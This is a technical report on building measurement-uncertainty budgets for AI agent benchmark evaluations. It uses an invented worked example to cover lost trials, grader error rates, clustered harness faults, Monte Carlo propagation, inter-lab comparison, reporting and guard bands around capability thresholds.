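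Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent understates uncertainty, and more attempts per task make the error worse. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The standard uncertainty was 2.5 points when they treated the 400 trials as independent and 7.3 points when they accounted for the grouping of trials by task. As they increased the attempts to 100 per task, the estimate that assumed independence kept shrinking, although the evaluation still covered only 20 tasks.

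Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a fixed number of attempts over as many tasks as possible when the claim is about tasks of this kind in general. With 500 similar tasks and one attempt at each, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks would fall from 4.0 to 1.8 points. More attempts are the only way to reduce the scatter when the claim is about a fixed set of tasks.

The assumption of random sampling is often doubtful. Benchmark designers choose tasks for difficulty, clear outcomes or convenience, and the formula doesn't account for the resulting bias. Tasks may also come in related groups. Nguyen observes that tasks from the same code repository tend to succeed and fail together, so 200 tasks from 20 repositories provide less information than 200 unrelated ones.

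An evaluator can treat some levels of a benchmark as fixed and others as sampled. The benchmark by D'Oro and colleagues has 15 mobile apps, each with many scenarios. They chose the apps deliberately, so their method keeps all 15 and resamples the scenarios within each. The interval applies to similar scenarios in these apps, but not to other apps.

### When one fault affects many trials

The term σ_w²/(nm) assumes that trial outcomes are independent for a given task. Harness faults often break this assumption because trials share hosts, networks and model providers.

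Suppose an evaluator runs 500 trials in 25 batches of 20, and provider faults ruin 5% of trials on average. If the faults strike trials independently, the share of ruined trials has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If each outage instead ruins a whole batch, the average is still 5%, but the standard deviation is 4.4 points. Most evaluations of this size would lose at most two batches, and a few would lose three or more.

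Usually the correlation is weaker. Let each trial have variance σ², and let any two trials in the same batch have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of m trials contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the batch mean:

(σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. With m = 20, the factor is 20 for the outages that ruin whole batches, where ρ = 1, and 1.95 when ρ = 0.05. Even this small correlation nearly doubles the variance, so 475 trials give about as much precision as 244 independent ones.

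Such a correlation is hard to see in the results. With a within-task variance of 0.08, it implies that harness conditions shift the true pass rate between batches with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of 6.2 points between batches of 20, so individual batches may not look unusual.

Comparing the scatter of complete runs with the scatter that independent trials would produce can reveal shared faults. For a run of 500 tasks with mean success rate p, independent trials give a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/500), reached only if all tasks are equally hard. In the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the observed scatter stayed below this limit, so shared faults aren't needed to explain it. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature zero came close, with 1.8 percentage points against a limit of 1.9. Because SWE-bench tasks vary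 widely in difficulty, independent trials should produce less scatter than the limit, so this result hints that something affected whole runs. But the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten runs, and as the largest of 12 it may be high by chance.

A better test is to label every trial with its host, start time and session, and estimate how much variance each of these factors contributes. This works only if the schedule mixes the tasks. If all five attempts at a task run in the same batch, nobody can tell whether failures came from the task's difficulty or from conditions at the time.

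To compare two agents, Nguyen interleaves their trials in one job queue. The agents then share the machine's load and the time of day, so much of the effect of any disturbance cancels in the difference between their scores. Nothing cancels in a single agent's score, so the evaluator should spread the trials over several sessions. If conditions vary independently between S sessions of equal size, their contribution to the standard uncertainty falls by a factor of √S compared with a single session.

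### Estimating several components together

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and ratings, extends the split of variance between tasks and trials to any number of conditions. Each condition, such as the task, the prompt or the session, is called a facet. An evaluator varies the facets in a pilot study and estimates a variance component for each facet and their interactions. In a decision study, the evaluator then uses these components to predict the uncertainty of other designs.

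Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language models under the name Total Evaluation Error. With N tasks, V versions of the prompt and R repeats, and leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the mean score is

σ²_task/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_task×prompt/(NV) + σ²_residual/(NVR)

Adding tasks does not reduce the prompt term, just as it does not reduce the judge term in Anand's formula. The same is true of any other facet that the evaluation holds at one value, such as the session if all runs share one.

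Omitting such a component makes confidence intervals less reliable as the evaluation grows. Suppose conditions in a single session shift the score of the invented evaluation with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluator counts only the 1.30 points of uncertainty from independent trials. A 95% confidence interval would then contain the true value only 88% of the time. With ten times as many trials in the same session, the interval would shrink to about a third of its width and contain the true value only 54% of the time.

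In Messing's tests on real data, when models rated political ideology on a scale, intervals based only on the usual sampling error contained the true value 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other components of error. In safety classification, where judge disagreement was the largest component, the figures were 80% and 93%. These tasks needed one reply each and no sandbox, so the sizes of these gaps don't carry over to agents. Messing's model also has no facet for the harness, so an evaluator would have to add one. Messing estimates that a pilot with 30 items, two prompts and three repeats, or 180 calls, is enough to identify the largest component.

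*Agent Evaluation Reliability* used the theory to predict how much adding tasks would improve model rankings. It measured reliability as the share of score variance that reflects lasting differences between models. Even unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks that models had attempted with only two scaffolds, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability was at least 0.935 when the same benchmarks were used to rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold, because the scaffold's effect is then part of the result.

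A hierarchical model estimates the components from individual passes and failures. It usually expresses the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects for the task, the session and so on, and assumes that effects of each kind follow a common distribution. A task with five passes in five attempts then gets an estimated pass rate somewhat below 100%, because the estimate also draws on results from the other tasks. In AI 800-3, such models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. According to NIST, the narrower intervals come from additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

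*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared four methods of estimating uncertainty on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. Ordinary confidence intervals and resampling of individual items ignored the hierarchical structure of the data and gave biased estimates that could make models look different when they were not. Resampling whole clusters accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. Bayesian hierarchical models were the most stable on the agent benchmark, where their estimate of the effect of reasoning on scores was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than that of cluster resampling.

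Log-odds are awkward for an uncertainty budget because every component must be in percentage points. A component's share of the variance can also depend on the scale. In Messing's safety data, where 94% of the verdicts were "safe", the largest component made up 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale. An evaluator who fits a hierarchical model should therefore use it to simulate repeated evaluations and enter the standard deviation of the simulated scores in the budget.

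### The two entries for the invented evaluation

The measurand statement names 100 fixed tasks, so the uncertainty budget needs an entry for variation between runs but not one for the choice of tasks. A reader who wants to apply the score to other, similar tasks has to add an entry for the choice of tasks.

| Source | Variance | Number | Standard uncertainty (points) | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
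| Variation within tasks | 0.08 | 475 trials | 1.30 | Always |
| Choice of tasks | 0.16 | 100 tasks | 4.0 | Claims about tasks of this kind |

Suppose the evaluator checks for shared faults by running one attempt at every task in each of five sessions, with about 95 graded trials per session. If the trials were independent, the session scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.08/95), or 2.9 points, which matches the observed value. The evaluator therefore enters 1.30 points in the budget without a design effect.

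Five sessions are weak evidence, because a standard deviation estimated from five values has a relative uncertainty of about 35%. If trials in batches of 20 had shared faults, with a correlation of 0.05 within each batch, the entry should have been 1.30 × √1.95, or 1.8 points.

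## Combining the components into one budget

The invented evaluation now has an estimate and a standard uncertainty for every known source of error. These errors affect the final score by different amounts, so the evaluator needs one formula that includes them all.

### The full measurement model

The simple model from the start of the report added a correction for grading to the pass rate. The size of that correction depends on the pass rate, so the full model replaces it with the grading formula:

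Y = (p + δ_lost + δ_hidden + δ_limits + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the pass rate of the graded trials (60.0%), and Se (0.95) and Sp (0.98) are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. With the corrections already found, Y is 61.8%.

The sensitivity coefficient for p and each δ is 1/0.93, or 1.075, so raising any of them by one point raises Y by 1.075 points. The coefficients for Se and Sp come from the audit of the grader.

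| Source | Cause | Type | Standard uncertainty (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | Mostly model | A | 1.30 | 1.075 | 1.40 | 31% |
| Lost trials | Harness | B | 1.44 | 1.075 | 1.55 | 38% |
| Hidden faults | Harness | B | 0.0 | 1.075 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Time limit | Harness | B | 0.30 | 1.075 | 0.33 | 2% |
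| Correct work that fails (Se) | Harness | A | 2.0 | −0.665 | 1.33 | 28% |
| Incorrect work that passes (Sp) | Harness | A | 1.0 | 0.410 | 0.41 | 3% |
| Combined | | | | | 2.53 | |
| Choice of tasks (only for claims about similar tasks) | Task set | A | 4.0 | 1.075 | 4.30 | |
| Combined, with choice of tasks | | | | | 4.99 | |

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 61.8% ± 5.1 points. An evaluator who reported only the pass rate and the variation between runs would have given 60.0% ± 2.6 points, an interval about half as wide.

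The harness accounts for about 70% of the variance. Its true share is somewhat higher, because some of the variation between runs comes from the sandbox and the grader. If staged replays showed that they caused an eighth of the variation between runs, the harness's share would be 73%.

JCGM warns against omitting any source that contributes meaningfully, because leaving one out can lead to a wrong decision. The line for hidden faults adds nothing to the total, but readers can see from it that someone looked for them.

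For a claim about similar tasks, the interval widens to 61.8% ± 10.0. For a claim about the same 100 tasks with any common scaffold, the extra line in the budget is for the choice of scaffold, estimated earlier at 4.6 points, and the result is 61.8% ± 11.1.

### Which repair would help most

Lost trials are the largest source of uncertainty in the budget. The table shows how much each improvement alone would reduce the combined standard uncertainty for the fixed set of tasks.

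| Change | Combined standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.53 |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | 2.33 |
| Check 480 correct solutions instead of 120 | 2.25 |
| Unlimited attempts per task | 2.11 |
| Rerun the 15 trials that crashed during setup | 2.09 |
| Recover all 25 lost trials | 2.00 |

Rerunning the 15 lost trials would help about as much as making an unlimited number of further attempts with a harness that still lost 5% of them. The evaluator should therefore recover the lost trials first, then check a larger number of correct solutions.

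The priorities are different for a claim about tasks of this kind, because the choice of tasks then makes up 74% of the variance. Removing every harness line would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 4.99 to 4.52 points. Using four times as many similar tasks would halve the 4.30 points from the choice of tasks.

### Comparing two models on the same harness

Evaluators often care more about the difference between two models than about either score. Suppose model B attempts the same tasks with the same scaffold and harness as the original model, A. B passes 256 of 475 graded trials, and another 25 trials are lost without a grade. The same corrections give B a score of 55.6%, 6.2 points below A's.

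If the grader is equally accurate for both models, the difference is

D = (y_A − y_B)/(Se + Sp − 1)

where y is a model's pass rate after the corrections for lost trials, hidden faults and limits. An error in Se or Sp now only stretches or shrinks the difference. The sensitivity coefficient for each is −D/0.93, or −0.067, so a two-point error in Se changes the difference by only 0.13 points.

An error in machine speed also partly cancels, because slow machines lower both scores. A gains 2 points per doubling of the time limit. If B gains 3, only the 1-point difference per doubling affects the comparison.

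| Source | A alone | B alone | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.98 |
| Lost trials | 1.55 | 1.55 | 2.19 |
| Time limit | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Se | 1.33 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| Sp | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Combined (points) | 2.53 | 2.50 | 2.96 |

Variation between runs does not cancel when models A and B are compared, because chance affects each model's trials independently. In the table, error from lost trials is also treated as not cancelling. Some of it would cancel if long attempts were more likely to crash for both models, but the evaluator would need evidence of this.

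A's lead is 6.2 ± 5.9 points, so A is probably better on these tasks. Combining the two budgets as if they were independent would give ±7.1 points, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the lead could easily be zero.

The cancellation fails if the grader's error rate differs between the models. Suppose B writes less conventional code, and the tests pass only 90% of its correct solutions. B's corrected score would then be 58.8%, and A's lead would shrink to about 3 points.

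Part of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks also cancels, because a hard task tends to be hard for both models. If the task pass rates of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference between them is 2 × 0.16 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.064. With 100 tasks and the grading correction, the choice of tasks contributes 2.7 points of uncertainty. It would contribute 6.1 points if the two models had been tested on separate random samples of tasks. The lead on tasks of this kind is 6.2 ± 8.0 points, so either model could be better.

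### When quadrature fails

Combining the budget lines in quadrature treats each sensitivity coefficient as constant over the range of plausible inputs. As JCGM notes, the interval from a coverage factor also relies on the measurand having a roughly normal distribution or a rescaled t-distribution. These approximations work well for a score near 60% but can fail badly elsewhere.

An agent might pass 3.0% of 475 trials on a very hard benchmark, graded by the same tests. The grader passes 2% of incorrect solutions, so most of these passes may be mistaken. The corrected score is 1.1%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points. Quadrature then gives an interval from −1.6% to 3.8%, which includes negative pass rates that are impossible.

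If an agent passes all 475 trials, the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/N) gives an uncertainty of zero. But by the rule of three, an agent with a true pass rate of 99.4% would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

Errors that can act in only one direction cause a different problem, because a symmetric interval misrepresents them. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the model provider served a weaker version of the model throughout the invented evaluation, and that this would have lowered the score by 10 points. The expected correction is +1.0 point and its standard deviation is 3.0 points. Adding this line in quadrature gives 62.8% ± 7.8. Because the fault cannot have raised the score, that interval extends too far down and not far enough up.

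A third difficulty is that the errors in Se and Sp may be correlated, because the audit estimated them from different solutions but possibly with the same reviewers. A lenient reviewer accepts some incorrect solutions as correct. This makes the estimate of Se too low, because the grader appears to have rejected correct work, and it can make the estimate of Sp too high, because some of the grader's mistaken passes look justified. Both errors raise the corrected score. With complete correlation, the two contributions would add up to 1.74 points instead of combining to 1.39, and the total would be 2.74 instead of 2.53.

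In the main table, p and δ_lost are also slightly correlated, because the evaluator calculated δ_lost from p. A pass rate one point higher would have made the correction 0.05 points more negative. Allowing for this lowers the total from 2.53 to 2.49 points, which makes no practical difference.

### Monte Carlo propagation

A supplement to the GUM, which JCGM published in 2008, describes a method that avoids these approximations. Instead of combining standard deviations, the evaluator simulates the whole calculation many times:

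1. Choose a probability distribution for each input, such as a rectangular one for δ_lost.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Put the values into the measurement model and calculate Y.
4. Repeat this, say, a million times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard uncertainty, and the range that contains the middle 95% of them as the interval.

Inputs that depend on one another need a joint distribution so that, for example, an unusually low Se tends to come with a high Sp. ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), the same supplement under another publisher, notes that the method can also give the shortest interval with the required probability, which is useful when the results are skewed.

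The evaluator can build physical limits into the simulation. For the agent with the very low score, this means discarding draws that give a negative true pass rate. The table compares the two methods.

| Case | Quadrature (k = 2) | Monte Carlo (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| The invented evaluation | about 57% to 67% | about 57% to 67% |
| Observed pass rate of 3.0% | −1.6% to 3.8% | 0% to 3.5% |
| One chance in ten of a 10-point fault | 55.0% to 70.7% | 57.0% to 73.5% |

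For the invented evaluation, the simulation would confirm the simple calculation. It is still worth running because it takes a few lines of code and shows whether quadrature was good enough. JCGM's 2024 draft collection of worked examples compares the two methods in several cases, including a power meter calibration in which the estimate of one input is exactly zero.

Monte Carlo propagation does not correct bad inputs. If the measurement model omits a source of error, or the evaluator assumes too narrow a distribution, the simulated interval will be too narrow.

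### Comparing the budget with other implementations

Laboratories can check their uncertainty budgets by measuring the same thing and comparing results. If the results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain, at least one of them has overlooked a source of error. Metrologists call the unexplained excess "dark uncertainty".

Suppose four teams run the invented evaluation on their own machines, each with its own implementation of the harness. A simple model for the result of team j is

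x_j = μ + λ_j + ε_j

Here μ is the common value, ε_j is the error that the team's budget accounts for, and λ_j is an unexplained effect of that team's implementation. If λ has a standard deviation τ, the dark uncertainty, and every budget gives the same uncertainty u, the variance between results should be τ² + u². Subtracting u² from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ².

The teams report 61.8%, 56.2%, 66.4% and 59.0%, which have a standard deviation of 4.35 points. They use the same tests and the same audit, so errors in Se and Sp shift all four results together and cannot explain the differences. The remaining lines of the budget predict a standard deviation of only 2.11 points. The dark uncertainty is therefore

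τ = √(4.35² − 2.11²) = 3.8 points

Four results are too few to estimate this well, but scatter this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Until the teams find the cause, each should add a line of 3.8 points to its budget, which raises the combined standard uncertainty from 2.53 to 4.6 points. Possolo's 2014 review, *Statistical Models and Computation to Evaluate Measurement Uncertainty*, lists combining independent results from different laboratories among the problems beyond the GUM's original techniques.

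The parity experiments by Shi and colleagues make this kind of comparison for agent evaluations on a large scale. When they moved a benchmark to Harbor, they ran the same agent and model on both the original harness and the new one, with the same tools, prompts and settings. They usually did three runs on each harness and calculated the standard error of each mean. The table gives five of the results.

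| Benchmark | Original score | Harbor score | Difference divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 51.3 ± 0.7 | 50.7 ± 0.5 | 0.7 |
| SWE-Lancer | 48.4 ± 1.0 | 47.6 ± 0.4 | 0.7 |
| FrontierCS | 68.9 ± 11.5 | 53.4 ± 9.9 | 1.0 |
| USACO | 40.3 ± 0.4 | 43.0 ± 1.4 | 1.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 40.0 ± 0.2 | 41.1 ± 0.5 | 2.0 |

The 1.1-point gap on LAB-Bench, which asks questions about figures in biology papers, is stronger evidence of a real difference than the 15.5-point gap on FrontierCS, a set of hard programming problems. The FrontierCS comparison used only ten tasks, and its scores varied greatly between runs.

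For 48 benchmarks, the published results include a nonzero standard error for both the original and the ported version. If the ratios in the last column reflected only variation between runs, the average of their squares would be about 1, or somewhat more because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard error. Dark uncertainty would raise it further. The actual average is 0.52, so the two versions agree more closely than variation between runs alone would predict.

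This is probably because Shi and colleagues debugged and reran adapters that failed the comparison. That is the right way to build an adapter, but it removes the failures that would have revealed the dark uncertainty between independent implementations. Shi and colleagues report that small differences in prompts, tool settings, base images or scoring scripts can shift scores by several points. The score differences before any debugging would be a better guide to the gap between two unchecked harnesses.

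The experiments also have limited power. The median standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so a one-point effect would usually go undetected. Both versions of a benchmark contain the same tasks and generally the same grading rules. A test that rejects correct solutions therefore lowers both scores equally, and agreement between the scores provides no information about Se or Sp.

The SWE-bench Verified comparison comes closest to one between separate laboratories. The agent scored 56.3% on the official leaderboard and 54.5% in Harbor, where the standard error was 0.7 points. The difference is 2.6 times that standard error, but this ratio ignores the scatter in the leaderboard score and so may overstate the evidence for an overlooked effect. Harbor's standard error comes from three runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for a single run. If the leaderboard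 score came from one run with the same scatter, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points and the ratio falls to 1.3.

### Objections to a GUM budget

A metrologist might object that crashes do not belong in an uncertainty budget. Under clause 3.4.7 of the GUM's central text, from JCGM, measures of uncertainty are not intended to account for blunders in recording or analysing data. On this view, an evaluator should correct a blunder or discard the result.

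Some harness failures are blunders in this sense. If someone enters the wrong access key and loses a batch, the evaluator should fix the key and rerun the batch rather than add a line to the budget. Shi and colleagues, for example, rerun trials after authentication errors or failed sandbox creation. But some lost trials can't be recovered without bias, and their missing outcomes leave doubt about the score. The 1.55 points in the budget represent that doubt and disappear if the evaluator recovers the trials.

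The clause is still an important warning because the grading fault that Chen found by replaying customer-service trials had raised overall success by 28.8 points, more than ten times the combined standard uncertainty in the invented evaluation. An evaluator should therefore test the harness for such mistakes before drawing up a budget.

Another objection is that metrology deals with quantities, while a grade is a class. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the GUM does not address uncertainty for classes without a natural order, such as types of land cover. It proposes giving each possible class a probability instead of stating a standard deviation.

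The objection applies to the grade of one trial but not to a pass rate, which is an ordinary quantity with a meaningful zero. The two approaches also fit together. In the invented evaluation, the audited error rates imply that a solution the grader passed has a 98.7% chance of being correct, and one it failed has a 7.6% chance. Averaging these probabilities over the 59.5% of trials that passed and the 40.5% that failed gives

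0.595 × 98.7% + 0.405 × 7.6% = 61.8%

which is the score in the budget. Bilson and colleagues likewise show how class probabilities can serve as inputs to a further measurement.

The GUM suite already covers one kind of pass/fail verdict, in which someone compares a measured quantity with a limit. For example, an inspector might check whether the mercury in a water sample is below a legal maximum, and use the measurement's uncertainty to calculate the probability that the sample complies. Some agent benchmarks use such verdicts. In GSO, agents have to make programs run faster, and Shi and colleagues found that 13 of its 102 reference solutions failed because timings varied between runs. For such tasks, the evaluator can repeat the timing and estimate the probability that the solution meets the requirement.

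Critics can object that Type B entries are guesses presented as measurements. In the invented evaluation, two of these entries, for lost trials and the time limit, make up 39% of the variance. JCGM concedes that evaluating uncertainty is not purely mathematical and that how well it is done depends on the understanding and diligence of the people doing it.

However, leaving a line out is also a judgement, because it treats the uncertainty as zero. A written entry at least lets readers disagree and recalculate. For lost trials, the limits of 57.0% and 62.0% follow from the counts, and only the distribution between them is a choice. A triangular distribution, which favours the middle, would give a combined uncertainty of 2.28 points. The most pessimistic choice, putting all the probability at the two limits, would give 3.35 points, so the choice matters but cannot raise the combined uncertainty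 above that figure.

The defence is weaker without such limits, as when nobody has audited the grader. The evaluator should then leave the score uncorrected and report the gap.

Statisticians may prefer one hierarchical model to a table of separate lines. Its log-odds scale keeps pass rates between 0 and 100%. Possolo argues that statistical models can handle every problem in the original GUM, along with harder ones, and notes that most of these models already existed when the GUM appeared.

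With enough data, a hierarchical model is usually the better way to estimate variation between runs, tasks and sessions. But pass/fail results alone are not enough to identify constant grading errors or the outcomes lost trials would have had, so the model needs the same audit results and assumptions about missing outcomes as the budget. A Bayesian model that included them would be close to a Monte Carlo version of the budget, with the advantage that the data could update the assumptions.

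The table is practical because an engineer can read it line by line, see that the lost trials matter most and decide to rerun them. JCGM asks only that an evaluation be rigorous enough for the people who will use the result, and accepts that a spreadsheet is sometimes sufficient. Quadrature is enough for a mid-range score with several attempts per task. The evaluator should fit the fuller model when scores are near 0 or 100%, there are few attempts per task or correlations are strong.

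## Reporting the budget and using it in decisions

Readers can check an uncertainty budget only if the evaluator publishes the counts and assumptions behind it. They may also have to use the result to decide, for example, which of two models to choose or whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

### A minimal report

The report for the invented evaluation starts with the outcome of every trial, for both models.

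| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials scheduled | 500 | 500 |
| Lost during setup | 15 | 12 |
| Lost later | 10 | 13 |
| Rerun | 0 | 0 |
| Graded | 475 | 475 |
| Passed | 285 | 256 |
| Failed at the one-hour limit | 60 | 75 |
| Failed after a normal stop | 130 | 144 |

The remaining information fits in a second table for each model. This is the one for model A.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
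| Measurand | Probability that one attempt by model A with scaffold S satisfies the instruction, averaged over the 100 listed tasks, in a working harness |
| Versions | Exact versions of the model, scaffold, task set, grader and sandbox; model provider; dates of the trials |
| Limits | One hour, stated to the agent and enforced by the runner; two cores and 4 GB, enforced by the sandbox |
| Resources delivered | 4 GB in every trial; working time equivalent to 50–72 minutes |
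| Lost trials | No reruns; pass rate of 57.0% if all would have failed, 62.0% if all would have passed |
| Transcript review | All 190 graded failures, with no hidden faults found; readers recognized 20 of 20 planted faults |
| Grader audit | Grader passed 114 of 120 correct solutions and failed 196 of 200 incorrect ones |
| Contributions to uncertainty (points) | Lost trials 1.55, variation between runs 1.40, Se 1.33, Sp 0.41, time limit 0.33, hidden faults 0.00 |
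| Result | 61.8% ± 5.1 points (k = 2); 60.0% before corrections |
| Wider claims | ± 10.0 points for similar tasks; ± 11.1 points for other common scaffolds |

With these entries, readers can replace an assumption they disagree with. Someone who thinks all the lost trials would have failed can put 57.0% into the grading formula and get 59.1%. The entry for limits includes how the evaluator enforced them because some evaluation software ignores a task's time limit by default.

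### What evaluators publish in 2026

Most public results omit basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the minimum information needed to repeat the evaluation, and 96.5% lacked at least one item. None of the agent results included the evaluation plan or the limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

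These figures may overstate how often settings go unreported. The audit used structured records, so it could count a setting as missing when a developer disclosed it only in the text of a report. But most of the published reports that McFadyen and colleagues examined also gave no time limit.

The SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench leaderboards have begun releasing transcripts alongside scores, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Kirgis and colleagues also want developers to release logs with every new model, using redaction or restricted access to protect private data and trade secrets. Outsiders could then count the lost trials.

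Official guidance covers part of the minimal report. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations, for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Under the guide, evaluators should keep full logs, record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and report standard errors or intervals.

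The network's guide does not call for a count of lost trials or explain how to combine different sources of uncertainty. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, although it notes that its practices apply to many of them. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* includes how to identify, quantify and communicate sources of uncertainty in its list of the field's open questions.

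### Rerun, regrade or reuse

A score is also hard to interpret if the tasks have changed since the evaluation. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted version numbers of the form x.y.z that show which old results remain valid. What an evaluator has to do depends on which part of the number changes.

| Part that changes | Required action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| x | Rerun the trials | New tasks, corrected instructions, different tools or resource limits |
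| y | Regrade the saved results | A less strict test, a closed loophole, a retuned judging model |
| z | Reuse the old scores | Documentation, repairs to an unreliable reference solution |

As with any repair to a faulty task, the evaluator has to run new trials if the instruction changes, but can regrade the saved final states if only the test changes. Regrading is impossible without those states. The evaluator also has to update the grader audit after regrading, because Se and Sp describe the old test.

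Terminal-Bench also puts pinning a software dependency (fixing it at one version) in the "reuse" category. This is safe only if no earlier change to the dependency affected any of the old trials.

The International Network's guide suggests a different scheme, in which the first number marks significant design changes, the second additions or adjustments, and the third bug fixes. Under that scheme, repairing a faulty test could change only the last number even if it raised scores by several points. Terminal-Bench's scheme is more useful for comparing scores because it classifies changes by their effect on old results.

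### What a small team can omit

A full budget takes a lot of work. Kirgis and colleagues say careful log analysis is rare because of the time and money it takes and the lack of accountability for skipping it. When CAISI, the AI standards centre at NIST, looked for cheating, it had too many transcripts to review by hand, so it used models to review them against a written rubric. The same approach can help find harness faults. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by CAISI, the UK's AISI and others, lists unclear instructions and unavailable tools among the things to look for.

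The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not say which practices a team with few resources should put first. The invented evaluation suggests starting with trial counts, versions and limits. The runner can record these automatically with almost no effort, so no team should omit them. The next step would be to read 60 randomly chosen failures, which would take ten hours at ten minutes each. If the readers found no faults, the team could put an upper bound of about 2 points on the effect of hidden faults.

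The sweep of time limits is easier to omit, because it required two more complete evaluations and its entry in the budget barely affects the total. A team cannot know in advance that the entry will be small, but it can use a sensitivity from a published sweep on similar tasks and label the entry as a Type B estimate.

Auditing the grader takes the most work. A team that can check only 20 correct solutions should publish the counts but leave the score uncorrected, because a correction based on so small an audit could make the score less accurate. It should still say that the stated interval leaves out grading errors. UKAS describes a similar rule for testing laboratories under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory that cannot rigorously evaluate a significant source of uncertainty must make a reasonable estimate and report the result in a way that does not give a false impression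 of the uncertainty.

Laboratories can also use a "top-down" approach instead of estimating every line separately. When several laboratories have tested the same method, another laboratory that shows it has the method under control can use the spread of their results as its standard uncertainty. The four teams in the invented comparison had a standard deviation of 4.35 points. A fifth team with a comparable harness could combine that figure in quadrature with the 1.39 points for errors in Se and Sp, which the teams shared, for a total of 4.6 points. Someone must organize the comparison first, though, and four teams give only a rough estimate.

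### Choosing between two models

To compare two independent results, laboratories often use the normalized error,

E_N = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²)

where U₁ and U₂ are the expanded uncertainties. If the results are equivalent, E_N should be between −1 and 1 about 95% of the time.

*Evaluation Cards* found 181 groups of results in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%, a fixed threshold that ignores sampling variation. For example, two scores 5 points apart, each with an expanded uncertainty of 5.1 points, have an E_N of 0.69 and are therefore compatible.

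Models A and B in the invented evaluation used the same harness, so using their full uncertainties gives a misleadingly low E_N of 0.87. UKAS recommends leaving out shared inputs. Counting only lost trials and variation between runs gives an E_N of 1.05, which agrees with the earlier result of 6.2 ± 5.9 points.

A buyer may also care about the size of the lead. If the error in the difference is normally distributed, there is a 98% chance that A is better than B on these tasks, but only an 86% chance that it is better by at least 3 points. If A costs more and a lead of less than 3 points would not justify the extra cost, the second probability is the one that matters.

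Comparing many models increases the risk of finding a false difference. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would, on average, find a false difference in about two of them.

### Guard bands

Some decisions compare a score with a fixed threshold rather than with another score. Suppose a steel rod must be no longer than 100.0 mm, and the expanded uncertainty of the measurement is 0.2 mm. A rod measured at 99.9 mm could still be too long. A cautious inspector accepts only rods that measure 99.8 mm or less. The 0.2 mm between this acceptance limit and the 100.0 mm limit is called a guard band.

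If the guard band equals the expanded uncertainty with k = 2, a rod measured exactly at the acceptance limit has about a 2.3% chance of being too long. This assumes normally distributed errors and no earlier information about the rods.

AI developers' safety policies often set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose the tasks in the invented evaluation measure a dangerous ability and the threshold is a true pass rate of 65%. The next table shows what an evaluator would conclude using a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty.

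| Basis for the decision | Score | Guard band | Acceptance limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate and variation between runs only | 60.0% | 2.6 points | 62.4% | Below the threshold |
| Full budget | 61.8% | 5.1 points | 59.9% | Undecided |
| Full budget after further work | 61.8% | 2.6 points | 62.4% | Below the threshold |

With the full budget, there is about a 10% chance that the true rate is 65% or higher. If we counted only the variation between runs, we would put that chance below one in ten thousand.

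The last row assumes that the evaluator recovers all the lost trials, checks 480 correct solutions instead of 120, and doubles the attempts per task without losing more trials. It also assumes the score stays the same. The combined standard uncertainty would then fall from 2.53 to 1.3 points.

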